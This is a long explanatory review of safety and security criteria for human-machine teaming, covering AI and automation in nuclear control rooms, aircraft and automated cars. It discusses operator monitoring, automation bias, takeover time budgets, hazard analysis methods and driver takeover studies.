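# Safety and Security Criteria for Human-Machine Teaming with Autonomous Systems, and the Case for Explicit Operator Rules

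## Operators, autonomous systems and the questions their interaction must answer

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine share a task and each depends on what the other does. Machines in reactors, aircraft, cars, ships and factories now perform control functions that people once did, and in most of these places a person remains to supervise, help, correct or take over from the machine. That person is the operator, who may work on site or remotely over a data link. Laws and technical standards have usually taken the operator for granted. As machines do more of the work, it becomes less obvious what the operator can reliably do and whether the rules should state the operator's job explicitly.

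Nuclear power plant control rooms are a good place to follow the change because they are adopting AI slowly. In its most limited role, an AI system only monitors the plant. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which regulators, plant licensees and technologists worked through a mock safety case for software that detects anomalies in live plant data. In a slightly larger role, AI advises the operator. *NuHF-Claw* (2026) presents an AI agent that supports operators as they work through procedures in a simulated digital control room. A built-in risk assessment restricts what the agent may recommend, and the operator makes the decision.

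Some software also controls equipment directly. Idaho National Laboratory (2026), in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, announced that its researchers and two universities had adjusted the power of PUR1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, from Idaho Falls. The commands went to an auxiliary control rod, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. The team first used a digital control loop, an ordinary automatic regulator, and then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns a control strategy by trial and reward. PUR1's own safety systems could override the commands throughout. The announcement is the laboratory's own publicity and gives no figures on how staff in Indiana supervised the experiment or how fast they could have intervened.

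### Automation and autonomy, safety and security

PUR1's digital control loop is an example of automation, in which a machine carries out a specific task by rules fixed in advance. The protection system that shuts a reactor down when a temperature or pressure passes a set limit is another example. An autonomous system, by contrast, can choose its response to situations its designers did not program case by case.

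Regulators draw this distinction slightly differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, treats a system as autonomous if training on data determines both when it acts and what it does. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024), which the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators issued jointly, instead bases the distinction on what the system can do, including whether it can compensate for failures without outside help. The trained model at PUR1 seems to meet the NRC's criterion, but it is doubtful that it meets the joint paper's, since the laboratory reports only that the model smoothed small power fluctuations in steady operation. A rule for "autonomous" systems would therefore cover different machines depending on which definition it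 used.

AI and autonomy are also separate properties. Lee and White point out that engineers can build autonomy without AI, and that many AI systems only support human decisions. US terminology has recently become harder to follow because the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, under an executive order of September 2026. The agency explains on its page *Super Intelligence* that both terms refer to the same technologies.

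Safety means preventing harm from faults or errors, and security means preventing harm from hostile action. The PUR1 experiment linked computers in Idaho, a reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia. A badly trained model could cause a wrong rod movement, as could an intruder who altered a message in transit. The operator might see the same reading in either case, but an intruder could choose when to cause the error. Engineers at Purdue hope that staff will one day monitor several reactors at once from a control room hundreds or thousands of miles away, and Purdue University acknowledges that the communications would then have to withstand cyberattack. Lee and White add that attackers could tamper with the data developers use to train the system, a route that older control software did not offer.

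The word "operator" is also less clear when people work remotely. Transport distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance, from a remote assistant, who gives information or permission while the machine keeps control. Somebody watching five reactors from another state could be doing either job, perhaps both in one shift.

### Four steps from advice to control

The NRC sets out four steps of autonomy above a baseline with no AI, and labels them "notional".

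At the step called insight, a machine assists human decisions in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News) describes a tool that fits this step, an assistant now offered to US plants for searching technical documents and operating experience. At collaboration, algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At operation, algorithms decide and act while a person oversees them. At full autonomy, the algorithm is responsible for operation, control and adaptation without relying on a human. Idaho National Laboratory is working toward this step with a project to demonstrate an AI-driven autonomous reactor, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

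The operator's job changes most when the system moves from collaboration to operation. An operator who vets a recommendation and then turns the switch is still doing the work. Once the algorithm turns the switch, the operator exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals for the machine, monitoring it and intervening when needed. Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding who does which task and who monitors whom. The monitoring is easy to overlook, and Lee and White ask designers who give a function to a machine to account properly for the monitoring task this creates for a human.

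In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA-led paper on electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to act but another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent has to monitor the other, which adds to its workload.

The NRC's ladder has a flaw, or at least a limit, because its levels combine how the human uses the machine with how much damage a mistake could do. Insight differs from collaboration in both respects, since only harmless uses count as insight. A system that merely informs an engineer who is designing a shutdown system therefore does not fit neatly at any level.

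### The four regions, and the moment when checking comes too late

Lee and White distinguish the amount of autonomy from the significance of a failure, and their model has an axis for each.

| | AI informs or recommends (insight, collaboration) | AI acts (operation, full autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three, e.g. help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, e.g. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
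| Failure has minimal or no effect | Region one | Region two |

PUR1 probably belongs in region two because, although software moved a rod automatically, the reactor was low-power and had independent safety systems. The same software on a large power reactor without independent safety systems would be in region four. The model gives no way to calculate which region a system belongs in, and it is not presented as quantifying the risk.

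Systems in the bottom row can also be more harmful than they look. Lee and White give the example of software that no one would call safety equipment, an AI system that analyses turbine maintenance data and finds items to cut. Less maintenance means more spurious turbine trips, some of which trip the reactor, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often than planned.

Regions three and four differ in whether a human can verify the output before it takes effect. In region three, a designer who receives a flawed AI-generated drawing can check it next week. An error that nobody finds may still sit in the plant for years, so this region calls for a robust verification process. In region four, a person might be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time, because the plant is already responding when the operator starts to look.

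From then on the operator works against a time budget. Intervention helps only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the right-hand side runs from the fault to the damage. The first two terms depend heavily on situation awareness: the operator's perception of the current state, understanding of it and expectation of what comes next. Someone who has been steering the process has most of that already. Someone who has been watching a steady display for six hours may have to rebuild it while the clock runs.

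Operators can also stop checking a machine's output when they have plenty of time. Automation bias is reliance on a machine's output, or on its silence, in place of one's own checking. Lee and White warn that operators who assume the machine is right in effect bypass verification, and that an operator who stops monitoring a system because it usually works no longer backs it up. A system classed as collaboration can therefore function as operation because the operator approves everything. Time pressure makes this worse. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) sorts nuclear uses of AI by whether they interact with the plant in real time. He would treat a tool that gives live advice to the control room as part of the control loop, while the same tool in an engineer's office leaves more time for analysis.

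When nobody can check the AI in time, Lee and White see two ways to stay safe: either the AI works properly, or sturdier equipment contains its failures. The first is hard to demonstrate. They write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for systems this complex. Bye writes that AI engineers may be content with answers that are right 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates around one in a million. That leaves the surrounding equipment, where a simple conventional device can limit what the AI may command, as the safety systems did at PUR1. Designers can also provide a fallback that brings the system to a safe condition when it cannot continue and nobody takes over.

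Safety analysts openly treat the operator as a piece of sturdy equipment when they include a credited human action, which is an operator action the analysis counts on to prevent or limit harm. The credit is justified only to the extent that evidence shows a person can finish the action in the time available. Bye insists that AI must not enter the control loop without human oversight, yet he also doubts that people can still intervene well after long periods of only monitoring. Both positions are reasonable, but the second raises doubts about how well the oversight required by the first would work.

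Still, there are reasons to keep a person there. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunction was a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those malfunction cases the pilots had to improvise because no checklist or procedure covered the problem. The analysis includes only successful rescues, so we can't infer from it how often a pilot in the same position fails.

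### What the interaction has to settle

Lee and White list six matters developers should consider when setting the level of trust between a human and an AI system. These matters come from human factors engineering, the practice of designing and testing equipment, tasks and staffing around what people can reliably do. The questions below apply them to the control room.

1. What must the human know about the system? Reactor operators can memorise a logic circuit and recognise when it misbehaves. A neural network offers nothing comparable to memorise, so training has to cover what its failures look like from outside. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".
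2. How does the human monitor the AI? Operators today catch a bad instrument by comparing it with another one. An AI system needs some equivalent, and the operator needs a reason to keep using it after months without a fault.
3. How does the AI monitor itself? New displays may have to show how uncertain an output is, with alarms for doubtful performance. A self-check that shares the main system's blind spot will stay quiet at the worst time.
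4. How does anyone recognise that intervention is needed? Either the human or the AI may spot it. If each design team assumes that the other side will, neither does.
5. How does control pass from one to the other? The transfer of a control function from machine to operator is a takeover. The interface has to support it in failure conditions as well as normal ones, and failure is when displays are least trustworthy.
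6. When, and how, may control go back? The return is called handback. An operator who has just corrected a rod position by hand may not know what misled the controller, and an early handback restores the fault along with the function.

The six have no numerical limits. Whoever applies them decides how many seconds a takeover may last or how much an operator must know, and making the six measurable is a separate task.

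They are also not binding. Lee and White open with a disclaimer that the document represents neither requirements nor guidance from any of the three regulators, and that any future guidance or rules would go through each agency's normal process. Acceptance of an AI system by one regulator does not commit the others. The NRC plan with the four steps is not binding either, because the agency states legally binding requirements only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. An explicit operator rule would be a binding provision that names the operator's duties, powers, qualifications or working conditions rather than merely presupposing them. Existing law often presupposes them. For example, US airworthiness rules require equipment that lets the flight crew intervene appropriately, and Neogi and colleagues observe that these rules implicitly assume the aircraft is the tool of a responsible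 pilot. Nuclear regulators have searched their own rules for similar assumptions.

Judging whether explicit rules would do better requires several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. Theory and hazard analysis can identify what the operator's task demands, but not how often people meet those demands. Experiments measure that, mostly in simulators and over hours, while real monitoring goes on for years. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail how an operator failed as the last safeguard, but they leave out the cases where an operator prevented an accident. Operating records also cover periods without accidents, though the company that runs the machines often decides what counts as an intervention. Security tests prove that an attack is possible but seldom show how likely it is. Assurance methods can apply all this evidence to a particular design, if someone supplies the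 numbers. Rule texts and legal argument establish who must do what and who is responsible for it, but not whether the operator is able to do it.

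## What theory and hazard analysis require of the operator's task

Designers can work out much of what an operator's job will demand before the system exists. They usually start with function allocation, which means dividing tasks between people and machines. In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. A designer who follows this list gives fast, repetitive calculation to the machine and leaves judgement in unusual situations to the person.

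The list is easy to apply, but it covers each task separately. A driver learns how slippery the road is partly by steering. If the car takes over because it steers better, the driver still has to watch the road but has lost one way of knowing its condition. Neogi and colleagues object to allocation by comparison on similar grounds. They argue that it treats human strengths as fixed, when these depend partly on the tools and tasks the designer provides, and that it overlooks the work that goes on between the two partners.

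Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work more finely, into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. The designer can decide separately how far to automate each. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Software that filters alarms in a control room is an example. Bye notes that operators often recognise the state of a plant from the pattern of its alarms. A filter that hides redundant alarms reduces noise but may also disrupt that pattern.

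### The work that remains

Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when designers automate everything they know how to automate, the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

The tasks that automation leaves to the operator are harder than the old job, and the operator gets less practice at them. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a novice when the controller fails. This is a bad time to lack skill, because a takeover usually means something is already wrong with the process. The operator may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last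 manual correction.

Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would lack. Bye's doubts about people who only monitor extend to a new generation that has only ever monitored. Even skilled operators need time to build situation awareness. Bainbridge writes that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

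Bainbridge called monitoring an automated process an impossible task. She cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems for the operator, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is also unclear what the operator should check the computer against. The computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and human judgement may not be good enough for that if it was not good enough to run the process.

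It matters to rule writers whether people monitor poorly by nature or because their jobs are badly designed. Neogi and colleagues point out that the Fitts report, often cited on this subject, describes people as poor *passive* monitors, not as poor monitors in general. On that reading, a designer can improve monitoring by giving the operator something to do, though experiments are needed to determine how much.

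Bainbridge's remedies are mostly meant to keep the operator active. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is not feasible. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

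Bainbridge advised against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Bye has since suggested something similar, which he calls "a wild idea": a language model would mix good and bad advice at random so that the operator has to stay engaged. Bainbridge's objection seems to apply here too. She also mentions a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

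Her paper is an argument based mostly on studies of control rooms and cockpits from the 1970s and early 1980s, and it gives no rate at which skill fades. Its most awkward conclusion for plant owners is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

### Observable, predictable and directable

If neither partner can do the whole job alone, the design has to support their interaction. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for this in robotics, which starts with how partners depend on each other. Some of these dependencies are hard requirements, as when a robot that cannot open doors needs someone to open one. Others involve optional help, such as a warning or a progress report, which Johnson and colleagues suspect distinguishes great teams from good ones.

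Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find the way then needs to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, automating a function creates a need to monitor it, which in turn creates needs for displays and training.

Johnson and colleagues require both the human and the machine to be observable, predictable and directable. To be observable, each must show the other the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge about the team, the task and the surroundings. A reactor controller would have to show its mode, its target power level and its confidence level in its readings. It would also need some sign that the operator is paying attention.

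Predictability means that each partner acts regularly enough for the other to plan around its actions. Software that learns makes this difficult. Neogi and colleagues describe a NASA-funded project in which researchers trained an agent to learn when a pilot wants a warning that the position sensors disagree. The agent's preferences settled after about 35 trials, but their final values depended on the starting values, and a different rule for ending the training could have produced a different warning threshold. Two aircraft might therefore warn the same pilot at different points.

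Directability means being able to influence what the other partner does, by command or by milder means such as suggestion. An emergency stop provides a crude form of it, because an operator with only a stop button cannot tell the machine to ignore one bad sensor and carry on.

Johnson and colleagues ask only for enough of each to support the cooperation the task needs, since too much information can be as bad as too little. In a related distinction, Bye expects little explanation of the machine's inner workings from AI but thinks explanations of what it is doing and why it reached a conclusion may be achievable.

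To decide what a particular design needs, the analyst fills in a table that breaks the job into subtasks, lists the knowledge and abilities each one requires, and rates different pairings of a performer and a supporter by colour. Suppose the subtask is to notice that a coolant-flow sensor has drifted. The AI might be rated yellow as performer, meaning it can do the task but not with complete reliability. The operator can support it only with a separate way to check the flow. If the operator's screen shows readings from the same sensor, the supporter's cell should be red, for no possible help, even if the design documents name the operator as the backup.

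### The operator as a controller

Hazard analysis looks for ways a system could cause harm. Traditional methods concentrate on parts that break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead models the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers, including the operator, send commands to a process and receive information back. In this model, an accident can happen even when every component works, because a controller gave the wrong command for the situation.

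Any controller needs a goal, a correct model of the process, feedback and a working means of action. For an operator supervising an AI that moves a reactor's control rods, the goal is to keep power below a limit, and the operator must know that this limit takes priority over the production target. The model is the operator's understanding of how the reactor and the AI behave, and of whether the operator or the AI currently has control. Feedback keeps that model up to date. The means of action is a command that still reaches the rods when the AI has failed.

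The analyst goes through the commands one by one and asks when each would be unsafe. Harm can result if the controller omits a command, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. If power is rising and the rods stay out, the display may be showing an old reading, or the operator may believe that the AI has already acted. The operator may also hesitate because managers have complained about unnecessary shutdowns, or may press the button and get no response. These causes need different remedies, and better training would help with only some of them.

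An operator who has no means of acting is not a credible backup, however attentive they are. In some proposed electric aircraft with eight rotors, software controls the individual rotors, and Neogi and colleagues doubt that a pilot could do anything useful after a catastrophic fault there.

Basic STPA also needs additions when two controllers share the work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed an extension, STPA-Teaming, to find unsafe combinations of commands. It covers gaps and overlaps in authority, transfers of authority, and mismatches between the controllers. For example, an AI and an operator may each respond to the same rise in power with a correction that would be safe alone, but together reduce power too far. The MIT team examined 101 interactions between components of aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to have more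 of these complex forms of shared control than systems already in use. The sample came mostly from the teaming literature and may not be representative.

Feedback must also arrive while it is still useful. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of drone deliveries, with five vehicles and 30 missions, and gave one vehicle a degraded battery. None of the monitoring schemes they tried detected the problem perfectly. The results depended on which agent had which information and when the check took place. Monitoring also added work, and overloaded agents delayed it until it was too late. Neogi and colleagues observe that in real operations, a missed check usually goes unnoticed if everything else is going well. The simulation used computational agents, so its detection rates do not measure human performance.

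If a hazard analysis leaves a dangerous scenario out of its model, a formal proof that the model is safe will not reveal the omission. Researchers at Iowa State University developed another extension, STPA+, to look for such omissions in the safety constraints, the process models and the controllers before the proof begins.

### Following a failure through two decision loops

In the control loop, the human and the machine are both controllers of the same process. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) concentrates on the points where information passes between them. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in design. The paper builds on existing work that gives the person and the machine separate decision loops, in which each observes, orients, decides and acts. The loops may run at very different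 speeds.

The example is a fictional airport where an AI advises air traffic controllers on landing order. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the AI recommends a place in the queue. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

The analyst first draws an activity diagram with one lane for the human and one for the machine, then marks every arrow that crosses between the lanes. Each of these arrows ends at an "observe" activity, because a message has no effect until the recipient takes it in. Here the important arrow runs from the machine's recommendation to the controller who reads it.

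Step three applies general types of failure to each arrow, using sets of questions that Larwood and colleagues call lenses. One lens covers human intent, meaning whether the person uses the output as the designer intended or misuses, abuses or disregards it. The other covers the machine's behaviour and has six parts. The right-hand column below applies them to the landing adviser.

| Property | Question | What could go wrong |
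|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable answer? | The proposed order wastes runway time |
| Bias | Do the bad answers have a pattern? | Small aircraft always wait longest |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same answer? | Two identical requests get different slots |
| Stability | Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? | A slight change in wind reshuffles the queue |
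| Uncertainty | Does the system handle and report confidence properly? | A guess looks like a firm recommendation |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the design conditions? | Advice becomes useless in unusual weather |

In step four, the analyst makes the general failures specific to the application. "The output is unstable" becomes "the recommended sequence keeps changing". "The output is not understandable in time" becomes two failures, because the controller may not understand a recommendation at all, or may understand it only after too much thought.

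Step five is to trace each failure forward to its effects and back to its causes. A controller who cannot understand the recommendation has to plan without it, so the AI has provided no benefit. If this keeps happening, the controller may stop reading the recommendations, or may start accepting them without understanding them, which resembles automation bias. Larwood and colleagues find two possible causes: data from the edge of the system's operating conditions, and an algorithm that rearranges the queue after small changes.

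Tracing the problem upstream affects the choice of remedy. An airport that knew only that its controllers ignored the AI would probably send them for training, when it might be better to stop the algorithm from responding to trivial changes. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept the AI's advice, and warning the controller when the system nears the limits of its design, though they admit that those limits are hard to detect.

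The method has had little testing. The airport is invented, the tracing step has no fixed procedure, and a security perspective has yet to be added. Security matters here because an attacker could deliberately cause several of the failures in the table. Larwood and colleagues intend the method to supplement human factors engineering and conventional safety analysis, and using it alone would be hard to justify.

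### The time budget in numbers

"Too much thought" becomes a testable criterion once somebody puts a number of seconds on it. Suppose a fault will cause damage after 90 seconds. The operator needs 20 seconds to detect it, 30 to diagnose it, 25 to decide what to do and 10 to act:

$$20 + 30 + 25 + 10 = 85 \leq 90$$

The operator succeeds with five seconds to spare. A remote operator who first had to spend six seconds proving their identity would be too late. An operator whose automatic controller masked the fault for 30 seconds, in the way Bainbridge described, would also be too late, because detection would take 50 seconds, bringing the total to 115 seconds.

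It also matters whether the four figures are averages or upper limits. Assume that they are averages, that each varies with a standard deviation of five seconds, and that they vary independently and follow a normal distribution. The total then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} = 10 \text{ seconds}$$

and the operator misses the deadline about 31% of the time. To bring that below 1%, the design would have to allow about 108 seconds. The true position could be worse, because a confusing fault is likely to slow detection, diagnosis and decision together. A criterion for takeover time should therefore state what proportion of operators must finish, and under what conditions.

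Bainbridge's remedy depends on how quickly the process fails. Manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator diagnoses the problem. A process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that the process should not be built. For failures between these speeds, well-rehearsed manual responses can give operators more time, provided they practise often on a realistic simulator. The 90-second fault probably belongs in this middle group, so the 85 seconds would depend on regular practice.

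Aviation safety analysts also have to decide whether to give credit for a pilot's response. Neogi and colleagues advise against relying on the pilot if there is too little time, if the pilot cannot maintain enough situation awareness, or if the necessary skills have faded. The time budget covers the first condition directly. Poor situation awareness and faded skills use up more of that budget by slowing diagnosis and action, and at some point they make the correct action unlikely however much time is available.

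### Can the human and the AI be analysed separately?

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at particular tasks, and its results feed into the probabilistic risk analysis of the whole plant. Bye asks whether analysts can keep using these methods for the human part and analyse the AI separately, or must analyse human and AI as one system.

He is fairly confident about the human part. Most modern methods start from the person's task, and he argues that the person's role in relation to the technology matters, not how engineers implemented it. He grants that digital controls and automation can introduce new kinds of failure, but doubts that AI adds further kinds. Larwood and colleagues built their list because they believe AI changes the ways a team can fail. The two views are partly compatible. An operator who receives erratic advice has much the same task whatever produced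 it, but the analyst still has to know that such advice is possible.

Bye's approach to the AI part depends on confining it. He gives the example of a machine-learning controller for the level of a tank in a chemical plant. Because its inputs and outputs are limited, engineers can test it for its intended use and learn what can go wrong and how likely it is, while backup safety systems limit the consequences. Large language models are harder to treat this way because they can produce false answers. Bye also warns of hidden links between systems that look separate, and wants validation to cover the whole system together with its users.

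Even two good separate analyses leave out one number. The probability that the AI fails and the operator misses it is

$$P(\text{AI fails}) \times P(\text{operator misses it, given that the AI has failed})$$

Suppose the AI fails once in 1,000 demands and the operator ordinarily misses one problem in 100. An analyst can multiply 0.001 by 0.01 to get the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. Often they will not be. The operator may be looking at the same faulty sensor as the AI, or may have stopped checking because the AI is nearly always right.

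Human reliability analysis has a standard formula for "high dependence" between tasks. If a person would normally fail at a task with probability *p*, the probability after a failure in the preceding task rises to

$$\frac{1 + p}{2}$$

which lies halfway between *p* and certain failure. With *p* at 0.01, the operator's chance of missing the problem becomes 0.505.

| Relationship between the failures | Operator misses the AI's failure | Both fail |
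|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 |
| High dependence | 0.505 | about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 |
| Complete dependence | 1 | 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 |

High dependence makes a double failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if the operator's and the AI's failures were independent. If better training cut the operator's ordinary miss rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the estimated probability of a double failure would fall tenfold under independence. Under high dependence it would hardly change, because the operator would still miss about half of the AI's failures. Giving the operator a separate sensor might help more by reducing that dependence.

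Analysts developed this formula for successive human tasks, such as one person taking a reading and a colleague checking it. Applying it to an AI and an operator is an analogy, and nothing here shows that one half is the right value. The real figure could even be lower than under independence if the AI's mistakes are so absurd that anyone would spot them. The calculation does show that a safety case has to justify how often it assumes the operator will miss an AI failure. If the one-in-a-million failure rate that Bye cites for nuclear process control is a rate per demand, an AI that fails once in 1,000 demands needs an operator who misses no more than one in 1,000 of those failures.

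All the inputs to these calculations are invented, and theory cannot supply real ones. Finding out whether diagnosis takes 30 seconds or 60, for example, requires timing operators as they diagnose the fault. Aviation standards already require analysts to describe the expected crew response to each failure. Analysts can draw on long experience for conventional cockpits, but not for new divisions of work. Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate assumptions about crew-machine interaction, although a standards subcommittee had begun drafting reports on the subject. They also found little data on how people succeed, rather than fail, in unexpected situations.

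## Experiments on monitoring, reliance and taking over

Most measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from studies of cars. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. An alarm then signals them to take over, and a computer records the takeover time, which is the time from the alarm until they first steer or brake. Researchers classify the cars using a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

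### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what causes this variation, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

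| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
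| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers use extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their seat, which explains the odd-looking result in the first row. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, people took nearly 20 seconds on average, presumably because they had the time. Takeover time therefore depends on drivers' willingness to hurry as well as their ability, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. A table of takeover times also doesn't directly show how much time drivers need, because the times depend on the budget the experimenter chose. A very short time may be a bad sign, since several of the studies recorded fast but hazardous braking or steering under pressure.

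Average takeover times also obscure how slow some drivers are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control in non-urgent situations, after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Reading made them significantly slower. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the researchers advised designers to plan for that range. The driver who took 25.7 seconds might have been much quicker in an emergency, which the experiment did not test.

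Studies of takeovers commonly use a time budget of seven seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed budget suits everyone. Researchers recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they judged success differently. One team wanted safe and efficient takeovers, while another asked older drivers and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15. In ten studies with usable figures, the typical takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget was on average 6.00 seconds longer.

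Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a buffer. They argue against giving everyone a minute, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The idea is sensible, but it makes the human backup depend on another prediction by the machine. If a camera misclassifies a drowsy driver as alert, the car will give the least time to someone who needs the most. The car must also detect the hazard early enough to give the driver that time.

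Some production cars give much less warning than drivers need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests at the limits of lane-keeping systems, in which the warning came about 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane in one vehicle and 0.47 seconds before in another. Even the shortest average takeover time in the collection by Zhang and colleagues was longer than that, so a driver who waits for the warning will usually be too late. In effect, drivers of these cars have to monitor them without an alarm, even if the manual describes takeover requests.

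Drivers can also respond quickly to a takeover request before they have looked at the road. The simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* found that between 17.9% and 25.6% of participants pressed the takeover key before their eyes returned to the road, so for a moment neither the car nor the driver was watching it. When the car issued a request to monitor the road before the request to take over, the share fell below 2.6%. A two-stage request seems an easy requirement to impose wherever the system can predict that it will reach its limits.

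### From the first reaction to regained control

Takeover time ends when the driver first acts. Drivers take longer to steer steadily again, and how much longer depends on what researchers measure.

| What counted as the end of the takeover | Result |
|---|---|
| First deliberate steering or braking, averaged over many studies | 2.72 s |
| Regaining control after pressing the takeover button | 3.89 s more on average, up to 21.20 s |
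| Speed and weaving settle on a simulated city road | 8 to 10 s |
| Drivers say "stable" aloud, in three experiments | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s on average |
| Position in the lane stabilises on a simulated motorway | 35 to 40 s |

The second row comes from *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*. Drivers in that study took 3.12 seconds to press the button, so they needed about seven seconds in all to regain control. The average driver would use all of the common seven-second budget, and slower drivers would exceed it.

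Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers' speed and weaving took 8 to 10 seconds to settle after a takeover, while their heart rate and skin conductance took longer. Drivers can evidently steer straight while still under strain, though it is unclear how much the strain matters if nothing else goes wrong. Gruden and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers kept their lane poorly for more than five minutes.

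The longest entry in the table comes from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Lateral control took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise in both, but after roughly the first ten seconds drivers steered more steadily if the handover had been predictable. In the attention-based drive, about half had learned by the third disengagement to keep their eyes on the road so that the automation stayed on. Merat and colleagues doubt that regular switch-offs are a practical way to keep drivers involved.

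Simulator studies don't show whether any of this happens in traffic. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers from recordings of cars with level 2 systems on real roads. After removing turns, lane changes and stops at lights, they had 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. Simulator studies usually measure response time from a takeover request, but many of these drivers acted without one because they decided for themselves that the car was not handling the situation.

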